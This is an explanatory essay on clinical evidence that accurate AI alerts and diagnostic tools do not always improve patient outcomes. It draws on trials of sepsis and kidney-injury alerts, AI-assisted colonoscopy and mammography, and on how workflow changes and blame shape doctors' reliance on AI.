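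The numbers are invented, but hospitals do report this kind of spillover. According to *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026), 30 of 48 studies of alerts from monitoring devices found mainly negative effects and 14 found positive ones. Frequent false alarms led staff to ignore alarms that could have signalled a real decline, and some staff turned alarms off. But Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians who received more drug warnings accepted more reminders about recommended care, perhaps because their patients were taking more drugs and needed more care.

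There is less evidence about how false alarms affect other patients. A nurse who spends half an hour on false alarms has that much less time for everyone else on the ward, but a study that follows only flagged patients, or only patients with sepsis, will not record what happened to the others.

### Whether sepsis alerts save lives

Sepsis alerts may still reduce deaths despite the false alarms. *Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) pooled 36 studies. In the 30 non-randomised studies, the risk of death was 31% lower with alerts (95% confidence interval 20% to 41%). In the six randomised trials it was 15% lower, but the interval ran from a 39% reduction to a 17% increase. *The Effect of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis on Mortality* (Ein Alshaeba, Marhoffer and Holleck, 2025) pooled seven randomised trials and found a similar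 result. Patients in the alert groups got antibiotics only about five minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

The two kinds of study do not contradict each other, because the trials were too small to rule out a reduction of 31%. But there are several reasons to think that the non-randomised studies exaggerate the benefit:

- **Care was already improving.** Many of these studies compare deaths before and after a hospital introduced alerts, so they credit the alerts with anything else that improved in the meantime. *Digital innovation in healthcare* (2025) examined 718,000 patients in the British National Health Service. The odds of death were 5% to 12% lower after hospital groups introduced sepsis screening, but after adjustment for existing trends, only two of the three groups still had a significant reduction.
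- **Alerts can change who gets the diagnosis.** Suppose 20 of 100 patients with diagnosed sepsis die. If alerts lead doctors to diagnose 25 milder cases, of whom one dies, the death rate falls from 20% to 17% without anyone being saved.
- **Staff do not respond to alerts at random.** Some studies compare patients according to how quickly staff responded to the alert. Staff may respond sooner when a case is easier to recognise or the ward is quieter, and either could affect survival.

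Zhang and colleagues also combined both kinds of study and estimated a 29% reduction. They started with the non-randomised results and updated them with the six trials. The trials carried little weight, so the combined estimate mostly reflects the non-randomised results, including any bias in them.

A much larger randomised trial has since found a benefit. Critical Care Reviews' *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* describes the SCREEN trial, which covered 60,055 patients in five Saudi hospitals between 2019 and 2021. The researchers turned on a simple rule-based alert in stages, in random order, until every ward had it. After adjustment for ward and time period, patients were 15% less likely to die in hospital within 90 days when staff could see the alerts (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%).

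Before adjustment there was no such difference, as 3.2% of patients died when staff could see the alerts and 3.1% died when they could not. But the COVID-19 pandemic began during the trial. Patients with visible alerts were admitted later on average, and 11.8% of them had COVID-19 at admission, compared with 5.2% of the others. This made adjustment necessary, but the adjusted result depends on how well the statistical model separated the effect of the alerts from that of the pandemic.

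The changes in care were also modest for such a large effect. Nurses acknowledged alerts for 73% of flagged patients, but only 14% of flagged patients had a lactate test, a standard blood test in sepsis, within 12 hours, compared with 10% when the alerts were hidden. More flagged patients received intravenous fluids, 14% compared with 7%. Some harms also increased, including new dialysis and a bowel infection linked to antibiotics. SCREEN is good evidence that simple alerts can help, but it doesn't establish how much.

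How much an alert can help also depends on how quickly staff already act. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026) describes a randomised trial in Thailand in which a model with an AUC of 0.93 reduced the median time to antibiotics from 50 minutes to 46. In an American trial, a simpler system that also notified a pharmacist reduced it from 3.0 hours to 2.3. The American hospital had more time to save, and the pharmacist may have been freer to act than a busy doctor. Faster treatment helps only if the treatment works, and the kidney-injury trials found no clear benefit to patients even when doctors responded to the alerts.

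### When staff have time for the advice

People can run out of attention for a tool even when it doesn't interrupt them. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a four-week trial of SHAKED, an assistant built on several language models that emergency doctors could open when they wanted advice. The trial compared 1,138 patients in two parallel units, only one of which had the assistant. Reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs to be clinically appropriate. Even so, the share of doctors using the assistant fell from 68% to 30% over the study, and patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units.

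The odds that a doctor would open SHAKED fell by 28% with each additional hour on shift (95% confidence interval 17% to 38%). At that rate, a doctor with a 60% chance of using it would have a 29% chance four hours later. Yesil attributes this to exhaustion, but doctors near the end of a shift may also have fewer new patients and more work to finish, which would give them less reason to ask for advice. Doctors used SHAKED more for radiology consultations, which suggests that they were choosing when it was worth the effort. The accurate advice made little difference here, but there were no reported injuries or other adverse events.

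RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, used the Epic Deterioration Index, which estimates every 15 minutes how likely a patient is to decline seriously. Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool* (2024) reports that the group first checked how often the alerts fired and for whom, and adjusted them because they were too sensitive. It then decided to send them to the rapid-response team, whose job is to treat patients who suddenly get worse, instead of to the bedside nurse or the patient's main doctor.

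The highest-risk alerts went straight to the team's phones. According to *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026), the system held back alerts about patients who were already in intensive care or had set off a similar alert in the past six hours. This addressed both repeated alerts and alerts about what staff already knew.

The results, published in *NEJM AI*, cover 23,132 high-risk patients in 11 hospitals. RWJBarnabas Health (2026) reports that the death rate among these patients fell from 23.1% before the alerts to 18.6% afterwards. Rapid-response teams attended 37.5% of the patients' hospital stays, up from 25.3%, but transfers to intensive care did not increase significantly.

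The study compared patients before and after the change, so it has the same weakness as many of the sepsis studies. The odds of death fell by 24%, or by 18% after adjusting for differences in the patients' risk. Other, unmeasured differences could explain more of the drop. The hospitals also trained staff and added alerts to the health record during the change, and RWJBarnabas Health attributes the benefit to the whole programme.

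The size of the effect is another reason for caution. If the alerts worked only by bringing the team to more patients, the adjusted figures would mean that the team saved roughly one life for every four additional stays it attended. That rate would be remarkable, but the alerts may also have brought the team sooner to patients it would have seen anyway. The hospitals could have tested the effect more convincingly by introducing the alerts in random order, as the Saudi trial did.

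## Correct warnings followed by useless or harmful treatment

A correct warning can reach someone in time to respond and still do no good, because nothing that person can do would help. The argument for accurate advice therefore depends on its fifth premise, that the person has a useful action to take. The evidence comes mostly from medicine, especially from alerts for acute kidney injury.

F. Perry Wilson, who led the kidney-alert trial at Yale, lists four ways an alert can fail in his lecture slides (Wilson (2025), *A Trial of a “Kidney Action Team” for Hospitalized Patients*). The doctor may already know about the problem, not care about it, have no specific action to take, or take an action that does not change the outcome. Wilson thinks many doctors don't know when a patient has a kidney injury and most would care if they did. He concludes that the main obstacle is a lack of actions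 that help.

### Risk and treatment effect

A patient's *risk* is the probability of a bad outcome. A *treatment effect* is the difference an action makes to the outcome. Most advisers predict risk, because hospital records show what happened to each patient but not what would have happened under a different treatment.

Suppose a model sorts 300 patients into three groups of 100 by their risk of dying, and the hospital has a drug it could give them.

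| Predicted risk | Deaths without the drug | Deaths with the drug | Lives saved by the drug |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 20% | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| 60% | 60 | 62 | -2 |

The model predicts deaths well, with an AUC of 0.80 and predictions that exactly match the death rates. But if the hospital has enough of the drug for 100 patients and gives it to those at highest risk, two more people die than if it treated nobody. Perhaps the highest-risk patients are too ill for the drug to work and too frail to tolerate its side effects. Giving the drug to the middle-risk group instead would save eight lives.

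High-risk patients often gain the most, because more of them would die without treatment. A drug that prevented a quarter of the deaths in every group would save 15 of the patients at highest risk and only one or two of those at lowest risk. The hospital can't tell from the model's accuracy which of these situations it is in, so it needs evidence about the drug.

### The Yale kidney-alert trial

Wilson and colleagues ran their 2021 trial in six hospitals of the Yale New Haven Health System. Acute kidney injury causes no symptoms, so doctors diagnose it from a rise in creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. The alert applied the standard definition, a rise of at least 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours or to 1.5 times the lowest level of the past week, so it was correct almost by definition. Only 11 of the 6,030 patients were wrongly identified as having the condition,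 because of laboratory errors.

For about half of the patients, chosen at random, a pop-up appeared whenever a doctor or another clinician who could write orders opened the record. The clinician could use it to add the injury to the patient's problem list or to open a menu of blood tests, urine tests and scans. It did not recommend any treatment for the individual patient. For the rest, the software recorded the alert without displaying it.

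The alerts changed care slightly. Staff documented the injury in 70.0% of patients with alerts and 63.0% of those without. Within a day, they ordered intravenous fluids for 38.4% compared with 34.8%, and a urine test for 17.0% compared with 14.9%. They consulted kidney specialists equally often in both groups. Patients with alerts did no better overall, with about the same combined rate of worsening injury, dialysis and death as those without.

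Overall deaths were also equal, but the hospitals differed.

| | Patients | Died within 14 days, with alerts | Died within 14 days, without alerts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four teaching hospitals | 5,265 | 7.9% | 9.0% |
| Two non-teaching hospitals | 765 | 15.6% | 8.6% |
| All six | 6,030 | 8.9% | 8.9% |

In the non-teaching hospitals, 59 of the 379 patients with alerts died. If they had died at the same rate as the patients without alerts, about 32 would have died.

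### Whether the alerts caused the deaths

Researchers who look at enough subgroups will find an alarming one by chance, so it matters which comparisons they planned. Wilson and colleagues planned to compare the six hospitals. They added a formal test for differences between hospitals before the alerts started at either of the two where patients later did worse. The test gave a borderline p-value of 0.05. They divided the hospitals into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the data.

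Dividing the hospitals by teaching status afterwards makes the result look stronger than it is. The difference in deaths at the two non-teaching hospitals has a p-value of 0.003, but six hospitals can form 15 pairs, and the alerts will look harmful in the worst pair even if they have no effect. Multiplying the p-value by 15, a crude correction, gives 0.045. This correction may be too strict, because teaching status is a natural way to divide hospitals and the researchers did not simply search for the worst pair.

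There are other reasons to take the harm seriously. The groups differed somewhat at the start, but after adjusting for this, patients with alerts were still 1.58 times as likely to die (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 2.31). The 8.6% death rate among patients without alerts matched the rate for kidney injury in the same two hospitals two years before the trial, so it was not unusually low. In an earlier trial by the same research group at another hospital, 7.7% of patients with alerts died, compared with 7.1% of those without, though that difference could easily be chance.

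If the alerts did cause deaths, nobody knows how. Wilson and colleagues suspected that the extra fluids had overloaded some patients, but accounting for fluids did not reduce the estimated effect. Orders for a fluid drip also rose by less than four percentage points across the trial. If the rise was similar in the non-teaching hospitals, it could not explain a seven-point increase in deaths even if every additional patient who got fluids had died.

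The researchers also checked breathing, oxygen levels, drugs, specialist consultations, the seniority of the staff who saw the alerts and the number of other alerts, which might have caused alert fatigue. According to Wilson's slides, none of the factors they measured accounted for more than 3% of the effect. With only 92 deaths in the two hospitals, the analysis could have missed a modest contribution from any one factor.

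Several explanations remain. The alerts may have distracted staff from more important problems, or pushed them to act when waiting would have been better, perhaps because they feared a lawsuit. Large hospitals may have safeguards, such as checks on drug doses, that catch the resulting mistakes. Different patients may also have died for different reasons. Wilson and colleagues call the finding "hypothesis generating" and say it is too early to blame the hospitals' non-teaching status. The evidence is strong enough to reject the assumption that a correct alert is harmless, but not to establish that these alerts caused deaths.

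### Giving doctors something specific to do

One objection is that the alert informed doctors of a problem but not of how to fix it. *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023) tested a more specific alert, which prompted doctors to stop a drug that may harm the kidneys. The trial included 5,060 patients with a kidney injury, all taking at least one of three kinds of such drugs: anti-inflammatory painkillers, certain blood-pressure drugs, and proton pump inhibitors, which reduce stomach acid.

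Within a day, doctors stopped at least one of the drugs for 61.1% of the patients with alerts and 55.9% of the others. Fewer patients with alerts got worse, needed dialysis or died (23.1% compared with 25.3%), but the difference was not statistically significant.

The three drugs show different reasons for the limited effect:

- **Painkillers.** Guidelines clearly recommend stopping them, and doctors already did so for 79% of patients without an alert. With alerts the share was 82%, so there was little left to gain.
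- **Blood-pressure drugs.** Doctors stopped them for 71% of patients with alerts and 62% without, but the patients did no better. These drugs reduce filtration in the kidney but may also improve its blood supply, so the harm and benefit of stopping them may cancel out.
- **Stomach-acid drugs.** Doctors stopped them for 22% of patients with alerts and 17% without. Among patients who took these drugs, 27% of those with alerts had a bad outcome, compared with 31% of the others, a statistically significant difference.

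Stopping stomach-acid drugs can't fully explain the apparent benefit for patients who were taking them. The alerts led doctors to stop the drugs for an additional five patients in 100. If those five had an average risk of a bad outcome, and stopping the drugs had eliminated it, there would have been between one and two fewer bad outcomes per 100 patients. The actual difference was about four. In the study's own analysis, stopping the drugs accounted for only 11% of the benefit. The rest may come from other changes in care, or from chance.

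Advice written by experts for each patient did not improve outcomes either. In the Kidney Action Team trial that Wilson's slides describe, a doctor and a pharmacist reviewed the records of 4,003 patients at seven hospitals, usually within an hour or so of the kidney injury, and recommended tests and treatments for most of them. They sent the recommendations to the patients' own doctors for only half of the patients, chosen at random. The doctors carried out 34% of the recommendations they were sent, and 24% of those that were withheld. In a survey with 188 responses, 78% of doctors called the advice helpful. But 19.8% of the patients in the group whose doctors were sent advice got worse, needed dialysis or died, compared with 18.4% in the other group.

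| Trial | What doctors received | Change in care | Worse, on dialysis or dead within 14 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yale, 2021 | The diagnosis and a menu of tests | Fluid drips ordered: 38.4% against 34.8% | 21.3% against 20.9% |
| Yale, 2023 | A prompt to stop particular drugs | Drug stopped: 61.1% against 55.9% | 23.1% against 25.3% |
| Kidney Action Team | Experts' recommendations for the patient | Recommendations carried out: 34% against 24% | 19.8% against 18.4% |

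All three interventions changed care only modestly, but the Chinese trial by Li and colleagues makes that a less convincing explanation for their failure. In that trial, which combined an alert with recommended care steps, doctors gave new intravenous fluids to 82.6% of the patients with alerts, compared with 61.8% of the others, and more than halved the use of anti-inflammatory painkillers. Kidney function was no better, and 19.9% of the patients with alerts died in hospital, compared with 17.7% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

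Acting earlier has not yet solved the problem. ACDIS's *AI-triggered nephrology consult fails to prevent acute kidney injury in trial* describes a University of Chicago study that used machine learning to find patients at risk before their kidneys failed. A high score triggered a visit from a kidney specialist, who reviewed the patient's fluids and drug doses. The visits did not prevent rises in creatinine. With only 180 patients, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. But Koyner, one of the investigators, told Pharmacy Times (2026) that researchers still need to learn which medication changes help such patients without causing other harms.

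Sometimes advice barely reaches the people who could act on it. In Kane-Gill (2026), *What MEnD-AKI Revealed About AI Alerts, With Sandra Kane-Gill, PharmD, MS*, pharmacists at eight hospitals reviewed a deep-learning model's predictions and passed recommendations to doctors. More than half of the alerts called for no action. The researchers had intended high-priority recommendations to reach doctors by phone, but only 12% did. Patients did not have significantly fewer serious kidney problems than with a passive alert. We can learn little from this result about whether the recommendations would have worked. The same is true of a Swedish trial in 65 primary care centres, which Créon (2026) discusses in *CKD Alerts Did Not Improve Primary Care Screening*. Alerts about missing tests for chronic kidney disease did not lead to more testing, so they had no chance to improve treatment.

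### The combined evidence on kidney alerts

The meta-analysis by Chen and colleagues covers 41,837 patients. For every 1,000 patients, it estimates 161 deaths with alerts and 167 without, a difference that chance could easily explain. It also estimates that 68 per 1,000 patients receive dialysis with alerts and 59 without. This increase is statistically significant, but Chen and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as very low.

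More dialysis could help if alerts lead doctors to start it for patients who need it and would otherwise have gone without. We would then hope to see fewer deaths, but there is no clear sign of that. Some patients may have had dialysis they didn't need.

The one encouraging result in the meta-analysis is that injuries got worse slightly less often with alerts, in 173 patients per 1,000 compared with 190 without them. Only five studies measured this, and the three randomised trials gave different results from the other two. In each trial, the rates with and without alerts differed by no more than 1.5 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

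In *Effects of nationwide alerting for acute kidney injury*, Xie, Geldsetzer and colleagues studied alerts in Wales using *regression discontinuity*, which avoids some of the problems of comparing hospitals before and after they introduce alerts. The Welsh system usually sends an alert when a patient's creatinine has risen by more than 50%. A patient with a 51% rise is nearly identical to one with a 49% rise but is much more likely to trigger an alert, so comparing patients just above and just below the threshold is almost as good as assigning alerts at random.

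The study covered more than 860,000 hospital admissions and 350,000 blood tests in the community. In hospital, alerts made doctors about six percentage points more likely to record the injury but had no detectable effect on deaths or readmissions. One health board had laboratory staff phone the patient's clinical team, and that did not help either.

The estimate is imprecise despite the many patients, because it depends only on those near the threshold. It is compatible with anything from a reduction of three percentage points in deaths within a year to an increase of nearly five. It also applies only to patients whose creatinine had risen by about 50%, and an alert could matter more for someone whose creatinine had tripled.

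Some programmes have helped patients. Wilson and colleagues cite one called NINJA, which reduced kidney injuries in children by targeting the drugs that cause them, and a British trial in which alerts, staff education and a set of care steps shortened hospital stays but did not reduce deaths. Doctors in the children's programme could remove a known cause. Kidney injury in hospitalised adults has many causes, and a treatment that helps one patient may do nothing for another or make them worse.

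### Choosing patients by expected benefit

If an alert helps some patients and harms others, its average effect can be close to zero. *Heterogenous effect of automated alerts on mortality* (Wissel, Percy and colleagues, 2025) examines whether this happens with deaths. *Uplift modelling*, a technique from marketing, tries to make use of such differences by predicting who will benefit. Marketers use it to avoid sending discounts to people who would have bought the product anyway.

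An uplift model for a kidney alert predicts each patient's probability of a bad outcome with the alert and without it. The patient's uplift score is the probability without the alert minus the probability with it. In the invented drug example, the scores would be 2, 8 and -2 percentage points, and the hospital would treat the middle group first.

Researchers can't check a single patient's score, because each patient either gets the alert or doesn't, but they can check the scores of a group with data from a randomised trial. If the model works, high-scoring patients who got alerts should have done better than high-scoring patients who didn't, and alerts should not have helped low-scoring patients.

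Researchers tried this on data from 2,278 patients in an earlier trial, in which kidney alerts had shown no average benefit. They trained the models on 70% of the patients and tested them on the rest. The typical increase in creatinine over three days was 5.3 percentage points smaller with alerts than without among patients with high uplift scores, and 5.3 points larger among those with low scores. An ordinary risk model did not separate the patients who did better with alerts from those who did worse. Patients with high scores tended to be older, were more often women, and had lower creatinine when the alert fired, so alerts may be most useful when kidney injury develops slowly.

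This is promising, but the test used fewer than 700 patients and measured creatinine over a few days, so it does not show that targeted alerts save lives. A model can also pick up chance differences in one trial that will not recur in the next group of patients.

ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Learning Alerts for Acute Kidney Injury* describes a stronger test, with 2,046 patients at four teaching hospitals. In one group, doctors get alerts only for patients the model predicts will benefit, and in the other, only for the remaining patients. Patients with similar scores are therefore randomly assigned to have an alert or not, whether their scores are high or low. A trial that only compared targeted alerts with no alerts could show that the alerts worked, but not that the targeting had helped. The trial includes no non-teaching hospitals, so it can't explain the deaths in the 2021 trial.

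### A warning about heart rhythm

Some drugs lengthen the QT interval, the part of the heartbeat in which the heart's main pumping chambers contract and recover. A very long interval can lead to a dangerous heart rhythm. *Impact of an Alert-Based Inpatient Clinical Decision Support Tool* (Rosenberg, 2025) studied an alert for ten such drugs across 178,097 hospitalisations in a Colorado hospital system. The alert fired when a doctor ordered one of the drugs for a patient whose QT interval had previously measured at least 500 milliseconds.

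The rule identified patients at higher risk. The probability of a prolonged interval after the order was 16.7% when the alert fired and 8.5% when it did not. Doctors responded to about 60% of the alerts by removing the order. But patients whose doctors removed the order were no less likely to have a prolonged interval or to die than those whose doctors kept it. The risk of a prolonged interval, adjusted for differences between patients, was also no lower after the hospitals introduced the alerts than before.

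One possible reason is that the alert flagged patients whose QT interval is long whether or not they take the drug. The study counted any later reading of 500 milliseconds or more as a case, so a patient who always has such readings would count even if the doctor cancelled the order. Doctors may also have ordered more heart tracings after an alert and so found more cases, which could have hidden a benefit. Patients with prolonged intervals were not significantly more likely to die in hospital than others, so preventing these cases might not have saved many lives.

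After the alerts were introduced, the odds of dying in hospital rose by 43% (95% confidence interval 9% to 88%), and the odds of dying within a year rose by 79%. These figures come from a before-and-after comparison, which has the same weakness here as in the sepsis studies. The hospitals introduced most of the alerts in 2016. Only 2.8% of the hospitalisations came before the alerts, and the later ones ran until 2024 and so included the COVID-19 pandemic. Rosenberg doubts that the alerts caused the deaths and suspects unmeasured differences between the patients. That explanation is more plausible, especially since removing the order made no difference to mortality.

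### Overdiagnosis and overtreatment

A correct warning can also do harm through *overdiagnosis*, the correct detection of a condition that would never have caused harm. Unlike a false alarm, an overdiagnosed cancer really is a cancer, but it grows so slowly that the person would have died of something else without noticing it. Overdiagnosis often leads to *overtreatment*, which is treatment that does the patient more harm than good, because doctors can seldom tell which cancers are harmless and so treat nearly all of them.

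An adviser that detects more disease scores better on sensitivity even if all the additional cases are harmless. To find out whether patients benefit, researchers have to track their later outcomes. If the additional cases were dangerous, finding them early should reduce advanced cancers and deaths in the following years.

### More polyps in colonoscopy

AI helps doctors find more adenomas, which are growths in the bowel that can become cancer. *Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Colonoscopy for Polyp Detection* (Soleymanjahi, Huebner and colleagues, 2024) pooled 44 randomised trials with about 36,000 patients. Doctors found an average of 0.98 adenomas per examination with AI and 0.78 without it. They found almost the same number of advanced growths, the kind most likely to become cancer (0.16 with AI and 0.15 without). Doctors using AI therefore found about 20 more adenomas in every 100 examinations,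 of which perhaps one was advanced.

Doctors using AI also removed more growths that could not become cancer. Hassan, Spadaccini and colleagues (2023) pooled 21 trials in *Real-Time Computer-Aided Detection of Colorectal Neoplasia During Colonoscopy* and found that doctors removed 0.52 such growths per examination with AI and 0.34 without it. Each removal takes time and carries a small risk of bleeding.

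Finding more adenomas also leads to more follow-up, because guidelines recommend that patients with several adenomas return sooner. Mori, Wang and colleagues (2023) estimated the effect in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Colonoscopy Surveillance After Polyp Removal*, using data from nine trials. Under American guidelines, 11.3% of patients examined with AI would need intensive follow-up, compared with 8.4% of those examined without it.

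No trial has followed patients long enough to show whether AI prevents bowel cancer, so estimates of the benefit come from simulations. An international panel used one for its guideline, *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy* (Foroutan, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025). For every 10,000 people screened, the simulation predicted about 11 fewer cancers and two fewer deaths over ten years, but 635 more follow-up colonoscopies, or nearly 60 for each cancer prevented.

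The panel advised against routine use of the AI, but only weakly. Someone who greatly fears cancer might accept the trade-off, and the simulation may underestimate the benefit, since small adenomas can take more than ten years to become cancer. A health service with long waiting lists has more reason to refuse the AI, because the additional follow-up would delay colonoscopies for people with symptoms.

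### Mammography, then and now

American clinics began using software to mark suspicious areas on mammograms in the late 1990s. *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton, Taplin and colleagues, 2007) examined records from 43 facilities, seven of which adopted the software. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and the biopsy rate rose by about 20%. But radiologists found only slightly more cancers with the software, 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms compared with 4.15 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

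The software later improved, but a larger study still found no benefit. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) compared about 500,000 mammograms that radiologists read with the software and 130,000 they read without it. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 either way. With the software, they found slightly more cases of ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts and in many women never will. Overdiagnosis is most likely in these cases.

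Modern AI has done much better. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read the lower-scoring mammograms and two read the highest-scoring ones, with the AI's marks to help them. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the first full results.

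| | With AI | Standard screening |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Invasive cancers found | 270 | 217 |
| Cancers in situ found | 68 | 45 |
| Women called back for more tests | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |

Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers with hardly any more false alarms, and they did 44% fewer readings. Most of the additional cancers were invasive, meaning they had already spread into surrounding tissue.

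Routine screening in Germany produced similar results. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) studied 463,094 women in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Radiologists who used AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 for those who did not, and called back slightly fewer women. A larger share of their biopsies found cancer, 65% compared with 59%. The radiologists chose when to use the AI, so this is weaker evidence than the Swedish trial.

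The results probably differ from those of the older software for more than one reason. The new AI is far more accurate, and in Sweden it also changed who read each mammogram, while the older software mainly added marks for radiologists to consider. The trial tested both changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

Whether the women benefit depends partly on *interval cancers*, which appear between screenings and tend to be aggressive. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 82 in the AI group of the same trial and 93 in the other group, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. These results show that AI screening was not appreciably worse, but the reduction could be due to chance.

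Screening with AI found 76 more cancers than standard screening, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the remaining 65 or so may be cancers that standard screening would have found in a later round, in which case the women started treatment earlier. Others may be overdiagnosed cancers, which would never have caused the women any trouble. Later screening rounds can help distinguish the two, because finding cancers early should reduce the number found later in the AI group, while overdiagnosis would not.

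## Changes in workflow and responsibility

Organisations that add an AI usually change other things too. They may assign fewer people to each case or expect each person to handle more cases, and people may start to worry about different kinds of blame. The sixth premise is that none of this happens. If that premise is false, an organisation can make more mistakes even though the AI is accurate and each person using it decides better than before.

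### Losing an independent check

Suppose two people independently read every scan at a hospital, and a patient gets further tests if either of them sees signs of cancer. Each reader misses 10% of cancers. If their errors are unrelated, they both miss 10% of that 10%, or 1%. The hospital then replaces one reader with an AI that misses only 5%. The other reader now sees the AI's output before deciding, tends to trust it, and misses 60% of the cancers the AI misses. Together they miss 60% of 5%, or 3%, which is three times as many as before, even though the AI misses half as many as the reader it replaced.

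The table shows this and two other arrangements for 1,000 patients with cancer.

| Who reads the scans | Missed by the first reader or the AI | Share of these that the others also miss | Missed by everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two independent readers | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| The AI and a reader who sees its output | 50 | 60% | 30 |
| The AI and two readers who both see its output | 50 | 36% | 18 |
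| The AI and a reader who decides first | 50 | 10% | 5 |

In the third row, the hospital keeps both readers but misses more cancers than before, because both now tend to miss the cancers the AI misses.

An ordinary trial would compare one reader with the AI to one reader without it. It would correctly show a large improvement, because the remaining reader missed 100 of the 1,000 cancers when working alone and misses only 30 with the AI. It would not reveal the harm from losing the other reader, because neither arm of the trial includes that reader.

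The reader and the AI do as well as the original two readers only if the remaining reader misses no more than 20% of the cancers that the AI misses. That share can exceed 20% because the reader defers to the AI, or because both find the same cancers hard to see. Having the reader decide first prevents only the deference. But two human readers also tend to struggle with the same scans. If the second reader in the original pair missed 30% of the cancers that the first one missed, that pair would already miss 3% of cancers, and switching would not increase the number missed. Before removing a reader, a hospital therefore needs to know how often its readers miss the same cancers.

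Removing a reader can work well, as it did in the Swedish mammography trial, where clinics kept a second radiologist only for the mammograms with the highest risk scores. Those were the cases where a second opinion was most likely to matter.

### What happens to the time saved

In a 2026 trial called ALLIANCE, Knitza and colleagues tested Prof. Valmed, a language model that European regulators have cleared for medical diagnosis. As MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports, they randomly assigned 82 doctors in Germany and Norway to diagnose three published cases with either the software or conventional tools. The cases were in rheumatology, and only about a quarter of the doctors were rheumatologists. Each doctor listed up to three possible diagnoses per case.

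| | Doctors with the software | Doctors with conventional tools | Software alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds | – |
| Top diagnosis correct | 33.3% | 35.0% | 33.3% |
| One of the three diagnoses correct | 49.2% | 39.2% | 47.6% |

The software more than halved the time but did not make the top diagnosis more accurate than conventional tools did. The ten-point difference in the last row could be due to chance. According to Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026), both groups gave a first answer before using any tool, and their accuracy then rose by similar amounts, from 22.2% in the software group and 23.3% in the conventional-tools group. The software therefore seems to have helped about as much as an ordinary search.

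The trial's registration, which Syfrah reproduces, lists accuracy as the primary outcome and time as one of six secondary outcomes, so the software failed by the trial's main measure. A hospital that mainly wants to save time might still be satisfied, but it would need to know that accuracy had not fallen much, and the trial was too small to show this. With about 120 diagnoses in each group, a rough calculation gives a range for the change in accuracy from a drop of 13 percentage points to a gain of 10.

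Whether patients benefit also depends on how doctors use the time they save. If they see the same number of patients and spend the extra minutes examining them, patients may benefit. If they see more patients, they will make more correct diagnoses and more wrong ones. At the speeds in the trial, a doctor could diagnose about 38 cases an hour with the software and get 13 right, or 17 cases without it and get 6 right. Of the 21 additional patients, 7 would get a correct diagnosis and 14 a wrong one. This could be worthwhile if the patients would otherwise wait months for a diagnosis and a later doctor would catch the errors, but harmful if a wrong diagnosis ended the search for the right one.

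The doctors' overconfidence makes the second possibility more worrying. Those who used the software were 57% confident in their diagnoses on average, but only 33% of the diagnoses were right. The doctors with conventional tools were also overconfident, so the software may not be the cause. Still, a doctor who is too sure of a quick answer may not ask for a second opinion.

Managers can also misjudge how much time an AI saves. Suppose a doctor has an hour for ten cases and spends 4 minutes on each of eight easy ones and 14 minutes on each of two hard ones. An AI halves the time for the easy cases but does not help with the hard ones. If managers have only seen it tested on easy cases, they may double the quota to 20. Sixteen easy cases would then take 32 minutes, leaving 7 minutes for each of the four hard ones, half the time they took before. A quota of 13 would have left enough time for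 the hard cases.

There is little direct evidence on how organisations use the time that AI saves. *Pretrial risk assessment algorithms research* (TechYes, 2024) describes Esthappan's interviews with 27 American judges, who reported relying on automated risk scores to get through less serious cases quickly. That would be sensible if they spent the time saved on more serious cases, but the interviews do not establish that they did.

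### When following the AI is the safe choice

An AI can also change who gets the blame for a mistake. Suppose a doctor is 70% sure that an AI's recommendation is wrong. If the doctor follows it and it is wrong, they can partly blame the AI, so say they receive 1 unit of blame. If they override it and it was right, there will be a record that they ignored a correct recommendation, so say they receive 4 units. The expected blame is 0.7 units for following the recommendation and 1.2 for overriding it. A doctor who wants to minimize blame will therefore follow advice they think is probably wrong, and will override it only if they are more than 80% sure it is wrong.

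A doctor who follows AI advice to avoid blame can appear to over-rely on it even when they have judged the advice correctly. Training them to spot the AI's errors would do little good unless the hospital also changed how it assigns blame. If the hospital instead blamed doctors more for following wrong advice than for rejecting correct advice, as might happen at a hospital that distrusts AI, the doctor would reject advice that they think is probably right.

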